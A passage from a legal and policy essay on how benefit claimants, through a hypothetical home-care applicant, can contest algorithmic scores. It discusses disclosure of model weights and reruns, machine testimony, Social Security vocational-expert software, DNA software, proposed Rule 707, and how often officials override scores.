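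The order did not decide whether the board may use COMPAS. The court had allowed the due process claim to proceed in 2019, and the parties were in mediation as of May 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Flores v. Stanford*.

A protective order of this kind works better in a lawsuit about everyone's scores than in a hearing about one person's. Ms A's lawyer might learn that the tool counts bathing four times but be forbidden to tell her. The lawyer could still ask her many questions about bathing, but Ms A is the one who knows which of her answers in the assessment are wrong.

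### Why the judges came out differently

The Texas and Wisconsin courts dealt with almost the same secrecy but disagreed mainly about how much the score counted. Wisconsin's court accepted that COMPAS had only supported a conclusion the sentencing judge reached on other grounds. The Houston school district made the same argument about its teacher scores, but the magistrate judge did not believe it, because the district defined ineffective teachers by their scores and had a target for removing them. Neither court had much evidence of how officials actually use such scores.

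Loomis could also check more of what went into his score than a Houston teacher could. He knew how often the police had arrested him, whereas the teacher's score depended on the test results of pupils she had never met.

The stage of the case mattered too. Houston was asking to win without a trial, so the judge had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour, whereas Loomis was challenging a sentence already imposed. The New York ruling settled only who could look at the models, so it conflicts with neither. The plaintiffs obtained that ruling because a federal lawsuit lets parties demand documents from outsiders, and many benefit hearings offer no power as strong.

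Ms A's case falls between Loomis's and the Houston teachers'. She can check her answers, as Loomis could, but if the tool's output is binding, her score determines the outcome even more completely than a Houston teacher's did.

### What each level of access would let Ms A prove

In this table, Ms A has everything in the rows above as well as the new item.

| What Ms A gets | Wrong bathing rating | Wrong memory weight | Night seizures |
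|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Can describe her needs, but not show what the nurse recorded | Cannot find it | Cannot show that the tool ignores them |
| List of factors, with her answers | Can prove it, but not what it cost her | Cannot find it | Can show that no question covers them |
| Weights and thresholds | Can show that it cost ten hours | Can prove it, with evidence of the intended weight | Nothing more |
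| Reruns with changed answers | Can confirm the ten hours on the real software | Can check that the software uses the stated weight | Nothing more, as there is no answer to change |
| Validation data | Nothing more | Can see whether people with poor memories get too little | Can test whether 14 hours already allows for them |
| Source code | Nothing more | Can find the faulty line | Nothing more |

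Loomis had the list of factors. The lawyers in New York got the weights and some of the data behind them.

If the agency publishes a memory weight of 3 but its software mistakenly uses 1, Ms A can calculate that she should have 24 hours, not the 14 in her letter. If the agency publishes the mistaken weight instead, her calculation will match the letter and won't reveal the error.

Even without seeing the tool's weights, a claimant can learn something about how it works by having the agency rerun it with different inputs. For example, the agency might change her memory rating from 3 to 0 and find that she still gets 14 hours. That would seem odd for a tool that is supposed to give memory significant weight, though it wouldn't prove what the agency intended. For a model with hundreds of trees, reruns are probably the most useful thing she could have.

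Validation data compare the tool's results with what people turned out to need. If the data showed that 200 people with night seizures got 14 hours on average, and later assessments found that they needed 26, the agency could no longer say that its bands already allow for seizures. But an agency that never followed up with anyone, as in Idaho, has no such data to disclose.

Source code, which vendors guard most closely, adds the least to Ms A's own case. It matters more for finding mistakes that affect thousands of people, and for the machine evidence that prosecutors use in criminal trials.

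### Explanations that a computer writes

An agency that uses a complex model may offer a generated explanation instead of access to the model. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model even when every number in it is correct.

Suppose a model gives 24 hours of care to people who score at least 2 on both bathing and mobility, and 14 to everyone else. Ms A scores 1 on each, and both scores are too low. A common way to explain a result is to change one answer at a time and report what happens. Raising only her bathing score to 2 leaves her at 14 hours, and so does raising only her mobility score. Her decision letter therefore states that neither answer affected the result, and she drops both complaints, even though correcting both scores would have given her 24 hours.

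Other programs fit a simple formula that imitates the complex model for people like Ms A, and report that formula's weights. But two formulas can produce the same results in different ways. If older people in the records also fall more often, the imitation may use age where the real model uses falls, and Ms A will contest the wrong fact at her hearing. Rudin and her co-authors faced this difficulty when they tried, without seeing inside COMPAS, to put bounds on how much it relied on particular facts.

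Having a language model write the letter from the output alone is even worse, because the model can only give reasons that would plausibly explain a result of 14 hours. The officer can partly check all of these explanations by rerunning the tool. If the letter says that bathing was decisive, the officer can change the bathing rating and see whether the hours change.

### Objections to opening the tool

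Someone who knows that bathing counts four times as much as memory has a reason to exaggerate trouble with bathing. This is a fair worry when a tool relies on what people say about themselves, but a much weaker one when it relies on arrests. The worry is also weaker after the assessment, when the nurse has already recorded the answers. Even when the weights are secret, a care company that helps 500 applicants can work out which answers bring more hours, while Ms A, applying once, cannot.

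Vendors may lose money if competitors see their formulas. The New York judge thought that a protective order and the threat of damages addressed most of this risk, and noted that the law does not protect trade secrets absolutely. The Houston ruling goes further, since a government can always stop using the tool. Giving up a tool has drawbacks, however, as Idaho found when a publisher refused to release its manual and the state lost the tool. An agency would do better to agree with the vendor on access to the tool's logic before it signs the contract.

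The cost of rerunning a tool depends on its design. Houston had to reanalyse a whole school district to correct one teacher's score, but Ms A's hours depend only on her own answers, so rerunning her assessment should cost very little.

The hardest objection is that hearing officers cannot read code.

 

The lawyers in New York couldn't read the models either, even with an expert's help. An expert who charged $300 an hour and needed 40 hours would cost $12,000, roughly the cost of ten extra hours of care a week for a year at $23 an hour. Few people could pay that to contest a home-care award. It makes more sense for one expert to examine the code on everyone's behalf, and for the hearing to use the assessment answers, their weights and reruns of the tool, which an officer can follow.

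### Rulings and laws since 2025

Some recent European decisions favour access. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person facing an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Providing only a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access.

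That September, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of BOSCO, the software that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Access to the code mainly helps outsiders find formula errors, because they can compare the code with the published rules.

A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires state agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Ms A talks to a nurse and never to the software, so she would probably not get this notice. Even if she did, it would not include the tool's weights.

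An American ruling from May 2026 suggests that attorney-client privilege can also keep a tool's test results hidden. Job applicants suing Workday over alleged discrimination by its hiring software asked for the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which made it privileged. A protective order would not solve this problem, because the objection is to the other side seeing the material at all. The case concerns private hiring, but a government agency could have its own lawyers run the validation tests on a home-care formula and then try the same argument against Ms A.

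## Cross-examining evidence that a machine produced

Even if Ms A has the questionnaire, the weights and the thresholds, she may have nobody to question about them. *Goldberg* gave recipients a right to cross-examine adverse witnesses, but the evidence against Ms A is a form that a nurse filled in and a number that software calculated from it. She can question the nurse if the nurse attends, but whether she can do anything similar with the number depends on the purpose of cross-examination.

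### Four ways a witness can mislead

A nurse who tells a hearing officer that Ms A needs little help in the bath may have observed her poorly, may have forgotten, may be lying, or may mean something different from what the officer understands. In cross-examination, Ms A can test for all four problems by asking how long the nurse watched her, when the nurse recorded the rating, whether the agency had told nurses to keep scores low, and what "little" means.

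*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) identifies a machine counterpart for each of these weaknesses except memory loss, since software doesn't forget as a person does.

Roth calls the machine equivalent of lying "falsehood by design". Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A home-care formula would come close to this if an agency adjusted the weights until total spending fitted its budget, then told applicants that the result measured their needs.

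A machine's output can also be unclear. Roth imagines an eyewitness who says "damn sure" and means about 80 per cent sure, while the jury takes it to mean 99 per cent. The "14 hours" in Ms A's letter is unclear in the same way. It might mean that nearly everyone with her ratings needs between 13 and 15 hours, or that they need anything from 6 to 22.

Roth replaces faulty perception with analytical error, which covers both bugs and bad assumptions. She cites benefit systems in Colorado, California and Texas that mistranslated the eligibility rules and so wrongly paid or refused benefits. One of her examples of an assumption is closer to poor fit. A breath-testing machine uses a fixed ratio to convert breath alcohol to a blood level, but some defence experts argue that the true ratio varies noticeably from person to person. If they are right, the machine can work as its makers intended and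 still give the wrong result for a particular driver.

A machine's output therefore needs testing for much the same reasons as testimony, but spoken questions are a poor way to test it. A nurse who is asked twice may give a fuller answer, contradict herself, or admit that she was in a hurry, whereas running the formula again on the same ratings gives 14 every time, even if 14 is wrong.

### Who is the witness against Ms A?

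The nurse is the witness for the bathing rating. She was in the room, so all the usual questions make sense. But she did not choose the 14 hours and may be as surprised by the figure as Ms A is.

The agency may instead send a representative who reads the score into the record. Roth is wary of human experts who merely repeat a machine's output, because their presence suggests that someone has tested the output when nobody has. Ms A could question the representative, but he might not know any of the weights used to calculate the score.

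Some lawyers and courts have treated the programmer as the real speaker behind a machine's output. Roth rejects this, since designing a machine to report events does not make someone a witness to them. She compares the programmer to the professor who supervised an expert's doctorate. The professor shaped the expert's opinions, but nobody calls him to defend them at trial. The developer of Ms A's tool has never met her and can't say whether she manages on 14 hours. His evidence would still be useful, because he could explain that he meant memory to have a weight of 3, or that nobody thought about seizures. Roth accepts that a jury may sometimes need a programmer's testimony to judge the machine.

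That leaves the statement "Ms A needs 14 hours" without a human author. If the weights are a valid published rule, this doesn't matter much, because nobody has to testify in support of a rule. If the 14-hour figure is evidence, the agency is relying on a statement that nobody at the hearing can defend. Roth proposes treating the machine as a source whose credibility can be challenged by means other than cross-examination. She does not propose excluding such evidence generally. People turned to machines because human witnesses are often unreliable.

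### An engineer's accusers and a truck driver's doctors

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer who managed a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy Department revoked his security clearance, and the company discharged him. The government held hearings, but it kept much of the information against him secret and gave him no chance to question the people who had supplied it.

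The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). The opinion is best known for the principle that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. The Court thought this even more important when the evidence came from people who might have bad memories or bear a grudge.

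The first part of that reasoning suits Ms A, since her hours depend on a finding about her needs. The second part fits less well because it concerns human accusers, who may hold grudges, rather than formulas. The holding was also narrower than the principle. As the U.S. Supreme Court summarised it in 1964, officials could not take away Greene's job without confrontation and cross-examination "in the absence of explicit authorization from either the President or Congress". In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court confirmed that it had not reached the constitutional questions in Greene's case. Ms A could still use the Court's method. If her state's legislature never clearly allowed the agency to rely on undisclosed weights, a court should be slow to assume that it did.

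A later case is much less helpful to her. Pedro Perales, a San Antonio truck driver, hurt his back at work in 1965 and claimed Social Security disability benefits. His own doctor testified that he was disabled. The agency opposed his claim with written reports from specialists, one of whom thought he was exaggerating. None of the specialists who had examined him came to the hearing. The government called another doctor, who had never examined Perales, to explain the reports, and Perales lost.

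In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the majority held that a written report by a doctor who has examined the claimant can be enough to support a refusal, even over live testimony to the contrary, if the claimant has not used his right to subpoena the doctor. It gave nine reasons, including these:

- Each author was a practising physician who had examined Perales in person.
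- The doctors had no stake in the outcome.
- The reports set out tests and findings in detail.
- Five specialists had worked independently, and their reports did not conflict.
- Perales could have summoned the doctors and had not asked to.
- Live medical testimony at more than 20,000 hearings a year would cost a great deal.

Justice Douglas, dissenting with two others, thought cross-examination of the doctors essential in injury cases like this one.

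Most of the majority's reasons apply to the nurse's form, because the nurse examined Ms A and, in a system with subpoenas, Ms A can ask for one. They apply poorly to the figure of 14 hours, which came from a formula and not from an examination. Five runs of the tool on the same ratings agree because they repeat the same calculation, so they don't add evidence the way five agreeing doctors do. There is also no author to summon, unless the hearing officer is willing to call the developer.

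The state could reply that Ms A merely disagrees with a formula, and that the Court in *Perales* saw only "professional disagreement", with no attack on anyone's honesty. But Perales's doctor could read why the others disagreed and answer them point by point, which Ms A's doctor cannot do with a bare number. The Court also distinguished *Goldberg* partly because Perales was applying for benefits, not losing them, so someone like Bradley Ledgerwood, whose existing hours fell, has a stronger claim to question witnesses than a new applicant.

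Even the right to a subpoena is uncertain. According to the Social Security Administration's *AR 91-1(5)*, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours read *Perales* to entitle claimants to a subpoena when they ask to cross-examine an examining doctor. In a brief, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that another appeals court found only a right to request one. Under the agency's regulation, the claimant had to show that the evidence was reasonably necessary to present the case fully. This standard is hard to meet for someone challenging a hidden formula, because she may need the developer's answers to show that the developer's testimony is necessary.

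Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* has the same kind of limit, since it allows only as much cross-examination as a full disclosure of the facts requires. According to a House committee report that Douglas quoted, this was not a right to "unlimited" cross-examination, but it could extend to written evidence. The test is therefore whether questions would bring out anything new. Questions about the nurse's rating probably would, but questions about the score to a representative who knows nothing about the formula would not, and an agency could use that as a reason to refuse them.

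### Job numbers in Social Security hearings

Vocational expert testimony is the closest working example of Ms A's problem. The disability grid determines the outcome only when a case matches one of its rows. In many other cases, the judge still asks an expert what jobs the claimant could do and how many exist. The expert is a person under contract to the agency, but often gets the job numbers from software.

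Vocational experts need software because nobody has counted the jobs in each occupation. The government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* describes thousands of narrow occupations but does not list the number of jobs in each, and its last significant update was in 1991, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*. Federal statisticians count jobs in much broader groups. One group, for inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers, corresponds to 782 occupations in the dictionary, so someone has to divide the group's total among them.

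The crudest way to estimate the number of jobs in an occupation is to divide its group's total equally among the group's occupations. If a group has 100,000 jobs and 20 occupations, each occupation gets 5,000. Job Browser Pro, a commonly used program, first narrows the estimate to industries where the occupation is likely to exist. If one of the 20 occupations exists only in an industry with 8,000 of the group's jobs, and shares those with three other occupations, its estimate falls to 2,000.

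Michael Biestek, a former carpenter and construction labourer, had a degenerative spinal disease, hepatitis C and depression. At his hearing in 2015, a vocational expert testified that he could work as a bench assembler or a sorter, and that there were 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs. When his lawyer asked where the numbers came from, she cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics and her own surveys of the labour market. He asked for the surveys. She said they were in confidential client files, and he suggested removing the names. The judge interjected that he would not require it. Biestek got benefits only from May 2013, the month he turned 50, and lost more than three years of benefits as a result.

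In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Biestek. A court must accept an agency's findings of fact if they are supported by "substantial evidence", which means only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Biestek argued that an expert's testimony can never meet this standard once she has refused to hand over her data. Justice Kagan replied that some experts who refuse could still be believed. She gave the example of an expert with excellent credentials who describes how she surveyed employers, uses an accepted method and answers every question well. A claimant can test such an expert without the data by asking about her sources and methods. In other cases, Kagan wrote, a refusal could properly count against the expert and even decide the matter.

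Justice Gorsuch thought the real case looked nothing like the imagined one. The Bureau's numbers are not specific enough to have been the source, so everything rested on surveys that nobody else had seen. For all anyone could tell, the figures might have "come out of a hat". The majority declined to decide whether the evidence in Biestek's own case was good enough, because he had asked only for the general rule. (His lawyer had also stopped asking about the basis for the numbers after the judge refused the surveys.)

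*Biestek* is less damaging to people challenging software than it first appears. Kagan's argument depends on an expert who can explain her method when asked. An expert who can say only that the program produced the figure 120,000 cannot do this, and neither can a home-care representative who has only a printout. The case also concerned how much evidence a reviewing court needs. At the hearing itself, the judge decides by the preponderance of the evidence (what is more likely than not) and may find an unexplained number unconvincing.

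Appeals courts have disagreed about how much an expert must know about the software. In *Purdy v. Berryhill* (2018), the First Circuit accepted numbers from Job Browser Pro, which many experts use, over the objection that the expert had not explained how the program reached them. In *Chavez v. Berryhill* (2018), the Seventh Circuit sent a case back because an expert who used equal shares gave no reason to think the results were reliable. Kagan cited *Chavez* as an example of questioning an expert about method.

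Claimants' lawyers can also run the program themselves. In *Buck v. Berryhill* (2017), the Ninth Circuit sent a case back for reconsideration because the lawyer's numbers and the expert's, apparently from the same source, differed too much to ignore. It did much the same in *White v. Kijakazi* (2022). In *Wischmann v. Kijakazi* (2023), it was not persuaded by a lawyer's letter and some pages of printout, because nothing showed that the lawyer had used the program as an expert would. Running the program can therefore be a good substitute for questioning, but only if someone can explain how they produced the results. The claimant's side must also be able to buy the program, which is rarely possible with a state's home-care formula.

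### What a claimant may ask since 2025

New instructions for this testimony took effect in January 2025. In *SSR 24-3p*, the Social Security Administration expects experts to name their data sources and, where it applies, to explain their "general approach" to estimating job numbers. Its hearings manual (2025) requires both and describes the numbers as only general estimates. If the expert gives no explanation, the judge should ask for one, but a more detailed inquiry is "not usually required". The agency expects a claimant's representative to raise any challenge at the hearing, while the expert is there to answer.

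The ruling includes a worked example. An expert testifies that a claimant could be a fast-food worker. Federal data show 3,325,050 jobs in the relevant group, which covers six occupations. Equal shares would give each one

3,325,050 ÷ 6 = 554,175

The expert instead says that fast-food workers are more common than the other five, and puts their number at 1,300,000, about 39 per cent of the group. She bases this on her experience, training, observation and knowledge of job estimates.

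She doesn't explain why the share is 39 per cent rather than 25 or 60, although her claim that fast-food workers outnumber canteen operators is easy to believe. Her explanation still satisfies the ruling. The exact share hardly matters in this example, because 25 per cent would still be over 800,000 jobs. But for an occupation that is one of 782 in its group, the same kind of guess could decide the case.

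Here is roughly where the ruling leaves a claimant who wants to press the point:

| Question to the expert | Must the expert answer? | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which data did you use? | Yes | Whether they suit this occupation |
| How did you get from the group to this job? | Yes, in general terms | Why the share is this size |
| Which industries did you count? | The judge may think it too detailed | How the program divides jobs within an industry |
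| What does the program give if you leave one industry out? | Nothing in the ruling requires a rerun | How much the number depends on that choice |
| May I see your surveys? | Not automatically, after *Biestek* | Whether they support the number |
| How far off could the number be? | The judge may allow it | The true error, since nobody has counted |

Rohlfing, a claimants' lawyer who also worked on a brief supporting Biestek, raises the question about industries in *When Looking at Job Numbers, Why Does Industry Matter?* (2025). His *Biestek vs. SSR 24-3p* (2025) argues that an expert learns nothing reliable about the whole country from watching an occupation five or ten times, and that lawyers can use *Biestek* to answer a vague "general approach". He has a point, because Kagan's opinion treats questions about method as what makes up for missing data, so a judge who cuts them off weakens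 the case for believing the expert.

Piemonte is more pessimistic in *Piemonte's Perspective*, which is written for claimants' representatives. He thinks the ruling implicitly requires judges to stop all but superficial questioning, and that the agency wants to prevent lawyers from raising these problems for the first time in court. The agency says its reason is efficiency, because it handles millions of cases a year. Both accounts may be accurate. A claimant with no lawyer is in the worst position, because she is unlikely to know that the number of fast-food workers is an estimate.

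Even an expert who disclosed everything could not answer the last question in the table. Biestek's expert had surveys that she would not show, but nobody has a national count of bench assemblers to check an estimate against, so disclosure can reveal a bad method but not the size of the error. A similar problem arises in home care when an agency has never compared its awards with what people turned out to need.

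### DNA software in criminal trials

The Constitution gives criminal defendants an express right to confront the witnesses against them, but courts often hold that this right does not cover raw machine output. Roth describes a man who said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but held that it was not anyone's statement because software had placed it. The remaining question was whether the program worked properly.

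This distinction is harder to apply to DNA software. When a sample mixes several people's DNA, a program such as TrueAllele estimates how much more probable the DNA results are if the defendant contributed to the sample than if he did not. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), a murder case, New York's highest court rejected the argument that the program's source code was itself a witness. The defendant was entitled to question the developer, who had testified. The court also allowed the evidence even though the defence had not seen the code.

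A New Jersey appeals court approached the same program differently in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The trial judge had not yet decided whether the software was reliable enough to use. The appeals court held that the defence should first get the source code, under a protective order, so that its experts could examine it.

The two rulings came at different stages, but they also reflect different ideas of what a fair test is. The New York court was satisfied that the defence could question a person, whereas the New Jersey court wanted the defence to be able to inspect the program itself. Roth's account supports inspection, since a developer can sincerely describe what he meant the code to do and be wrong about what it does. Welton (2024) likewise disputes judges' claims that confronting a machine is impractical, and proposes rights suited to different kinds of machine. Neither ruling binds Ms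 A's hearing officer, because the confrontation right covers only criminal prosecutions. A state is also unlikely to bring in its developer for every dispute over ten hours of home care.

### Proposed Rule 707

In federal court, a judge must check that an expert's testimony rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Roth points out that, strictly speaking, this check does not apply to a machine's conclusion presented without a human expert. A party could therefore avoid the check by not calling an expert.

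Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same standard as an expert's testimony, according to the text printed in the National Law Review. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example, an AI diagnostic report showing that a doctor had missed something. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, and took comments until 16 February 2026.

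LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. That is a good answer when an expert presents the analysis, but it doesn't cover analysis offered without one. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth, who testified on the proposal, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested that "computer-generated conclusions" would describe the rule's target better than "machine-generated evidence".

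In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward and planned a small conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect until more than three years after that date.

Rule 707 would not govern Ms A's hearing even if it were adopted, because the Federal Rules of Evidence apply to federal courts. The Social Security Act expressly lets the agency hear evidence that a court would exclude, and state benefit hearings are usually informal too. This informality often helps claimants, who can submit a neighbour's letter without worrying about hearsay, but it also lets the agency submit an unexplained score.

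But admitting a score doesn't settle how much it proves. In *Biestek*, Gorsuch complained that some courts had confused these two questions, reasoning that because the evidence rules don't apply, anything an expert says is enough. The hearing officer can admit the printout and still find it weak evidence of what Ms A needs. This requires no new rule, as long as the output isn't binding.

### What fits into an hour on the telephone

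Roth's replacements for cross-examination are mostly meant for trials, with lawyers, experts and months to prepare. Benefit hearings are much shorter, and a Social Security hearing often lasts about an hour. The vocational expert testifies by telephone from home, often for ten minutes including the representative's questions. Suppose Ms A also has an hour-long hearing by telephone, with ten minutes for the tool's evidence.

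Testing the tool on altered answers is the best use of those minutes. Roth compares it to asking an expert a hypothetical question. If someone on the call has the software open, Ms A can ask for one run with bathing set to 2 and another with memory set to 0, and the officer can write down both results. This takes two or three minutes and no expertise. Otherwise, she needs to have asked for the runs beforehand. Roth also proposes that prosecutors disclose earlier runs of the same DNA sample under different assumptions. In Ms A's case, the agency would disclose any earlier assessment it ran and then replaced.

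Logs are nearly as practical, if the agency sends them in advance. Suppose the log shows that the nurse entered 2 for bathing on Monday and changed it to 1 on Thursday, without a second visit. Ms A can easily ask about that, and the nurse's answer will probably be the most useful evidence in the hearing. But a log can't show that the assessment gives an answer the wrong weight or leaves out a question. British criminal law deals with part of the same problem. When a machine's output depends on information supplied by a person, it requires proof that the information was accurate.

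Validation studies are harder to use. Roth warns that researchers often test software under ideal conditions, whereas people rely on it most in difficult cases. She also notes that a score is harder to check than a yes-or-no answer, because there may be no known true score. An average can hide a great deal as well. Suppose a study of 1,000 people finds that a home-care formula is wrong by two hours a week on average:

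(950 × 1.5 + 50 × 11.5) ÷ 1,000 = 2

The formula is off by an hour and a half for most people, but by eleven and a half hours for the 50 who have seizures. An officer who hears "accurate to within two hours" will wrongly trust it for someone with seizures. Nobody can work through such a study on the telephone, but Ms A can ask how many people with seizures were in it and how far off the formula was for them. If the agency doesn't know, the officer should give the study little weight in her case.

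An expert can help Ms A by giving evidence about Ms A herself. A letter from her neurologist takes five minutes to read and explains why someone with night seizures needs another person in the house. Under *Perales*, the officer may still prefer the agency's documents. Getting an expert on the software is not feasible for one hearing. A specialist who reviewed the code of a breath-testing machine used in New Jersey listed 19,500 errors and believed that nine could affect the result. The reviewing court still admitted the results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any error had produced a false reading. The state's supreme court did order changes to the program, which helped later drivers.

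The developer could answer questions in writing. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Ruling 24-3P Reference Materials* explain that vocational experts may already give evidence either as testimony or in written replies. Ms A might ask what weight the developer intended for memory, and whether the hours already allow for seizures. Written answers don't allow an immediate follow-up, but an answer like "memory should be 3" doesn't need one, and the next applicant with a memory problem could use it too.

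## How often officials depart from a score they are free to reject

Suppose the hearing officer believes Ms A's neurologist, notices that the questionnaire has no question about seizures, and works in a state where the 14 hours are only advisory. The law then allows the officer to award 24. But officials who can reject a score do so at very different rates. Call screeners in one Pennsylvania county rejected about a third of the results that the county had labelled mandatory, while clerks in Polish job centres rarely changed results that were meant as advice.

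### What it costs an official to disagree

Officials can usually accept a score with a click, but to reject it they may need to write an explanation, get a supervisor's signature or provide proof that meets a set standard. The agency may also count rejections, as Australia's department planned to do with the override button in its aged care software. Some criminal justice agencies cap the share of cases in which staff may depart from a risk score.

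Most of these conditions have a sensible purpose. An agency can learn from written reasons where its tool goes wrong, and requiring a second signature can stop an official from doing favours. But the conditions add work only when an official departs from the score. If each departure takes an officer another 40 minutes, two in a day may leave her time for one fewer hearing, and her manager will notice that more easily than any improvement in the two decisions.

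A cap on how often officials may depart from the score is harder to defend. An agency that sets one at 5 per cent assumes it already knows how often the tool is wrong. If the tool leaves out the serious needs of eight people in every hundred, officials can depart from the score for only the first five, and the other three lose out.

A burden of proof affects even a judge with plenty of time, because it settles who loses when the evidence is unclear. There is a lot of law on this in US sex-offender registration, where judges can openly reject the score.

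### Registration levels in New York and New Jersey

Before someone convicted of a sex offence leaves prison in New York, a state board fills in a points form. A score of up to 70 puts the person at a presumptive level one, and a score of 110 or more puts them at level three. Level one generally means registering for 20 years, while level three generally means registering for life and having more information made public. A judge then holds a hearing and may depart from the presumptive level.

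The test for a departure comes from *People v. Gillotti* (2014). Judge Cannataro, in *The People &c. v. Hikeem Green*, restated it for the state's highest court in May 2026. Someone who wants a lower level must get through three steps:

1. The circumstance he relies on must be of a kind, or present to a degree, that the state's guidelines do not adequately take into account. This is a question of law.
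2. He must prove that the circumstance exists, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).
3. The judge must then weigh everything and decide that the presumptive level overstates the danger.

The first step is close to a legal definition of poor fit. Ms A's seizures would pass it easily.

Gillotti scored 55 points, a presumptive level one. The board still recommended level two, and prosecutors sought level three by adding points under other factors. Appeals courts had disagreed about how much proof a person needs to get a lower level. The highest court chose the easier standard and sent Gillotti's case back. He had an expert's report and testimony from friends and relatives, but in July the New York Appellate Division (2014) found that he had not proved any ground for a departure.

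Not all lower courts switched to the easier standard. In *People v Anthony* (2023), a New York Court of Appeals case, the hearing court had still required "clear and convincing evidence", the harder standard.

Hikeem Green, convicted of sex trafficking, had 115 points. The form gave him none for his living and work situation, meaning that it did not raise his risk, but he argued that it actually lowered it. In the three and a half years since his release he had become a truck driver and started a freight business, and he had letters of support from his family. The hearing judge refused a departure without explaining why, and an appeals court thought the guidelines already covered these circumstances. Cannataro disagreed on the law, reasoning that a score of zero does not stop someone from arguing that his circumstances reduce the risk by more than the form allows. Green still lost, because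 the court accepted that he had failed at the second step.

Judge Garcia objected that courts would now have to consider jobs and family support that a prisoner only expects to have. If the prisoner never gets them, prosecutors have no similar chance to raise the level later. This worry about predictions is fair, but it hardly applies to Green, who had been working for years.

New York's guidelines expect departures to be "the exception – not the rule". A low rate there may therefore mean only that judges are following instructions. It also depends on what one counts. Suppose 400 people receive a level and 100 ask for a lower one. If 60 raise something the form leaves out, half of those prove it, and the judge is persuaded by a third of the proven cases, then

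100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 10

people succeed. That is 10 per cent of the requests but only 2.5 per cent of the levels, and a report could honestly give either figure.

New Jersey has a similar points form, the Registrant Risk Assessment Scale. In *Matter of Registrant GB* (1996), the state's Supreme Court considered what experts may contribute when someone challenges his result. As quoted in a later opinion on the New Jersey Courts website, the court held that the Scale is "presumptively accurate" and binds the judge unless the person presents individual facts that would justify not relying on it. If he does, the judge should not "blindly follow" the number. Doing well in treatment, for example, may justify a lower tier.

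The exception is about the individual, and the state's highest court had already upheld the Scale. Someone who argues that the Scale gives a factor too much weight for everyone is therefore likely to fail, however good their expert is. Under such a rule, Ms A could argue about her seizures, and probably about her bathing rating, but she would have trouble challenging the weight given to memory.

Arguing against a score can be expensive even where the rules allow it. A registrant, M.J.B., had 52 points, 16 above the low-risk limit. He asked the judge to exclude his scores and to place him in a lower tier. According to the New Jersey Courts opinion, the judge held hearings on three separate days and heard from a forensic psychologist, who thought his risk was low. Few people disputing ten hours of home care could present a case like this.

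### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best measurement of how often officials override a score comes from a mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare call screeners a tool that rates each call from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The screener decides whether to send someone to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child will end up in foster care or another placement reaches 18, the software marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

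For a time, a fault fed some wrong information into the tool, often zeros where the family had a record. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with what the screeners did up to December 2017. They excluded calls where the screener had no choice, such as those alleging sexual abuse, leaving 11,802 calls.

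Screeners sent for investigation 66 per cent of the calls marked mandatory, so they rejected the label about a third of the time. When the label was a mistake, they rejected it 43 per cent of the time. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among calls showing a score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

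The screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, which suggests they were not just ignoring it. This matters because anyone who ignores a wrong score will seem to have caught it. Before the tool existed, the screeners investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, so they had not simply become more cautious about everything.

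The screeners had advantages that many officials lack. They could look up the family's actual records in another system, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The fault also caused what was in effect an input error, the easiest kind to spot with the right records open. A hearing officer who has only Ms A's total has nothing to compare it with, and the study gives little reason to think even these screeners would notice a wrong weight.

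### Clerks who worked around the tool

Poland's job centres used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each piece of information about an unemployed person earned from 0 to 8 points, and the total put the person in one of three profiles. Some questions sounded open but had fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, says there were 22 possible answers to the question about the main obstacle to finding work. By HIIG's figures, 2 per cent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

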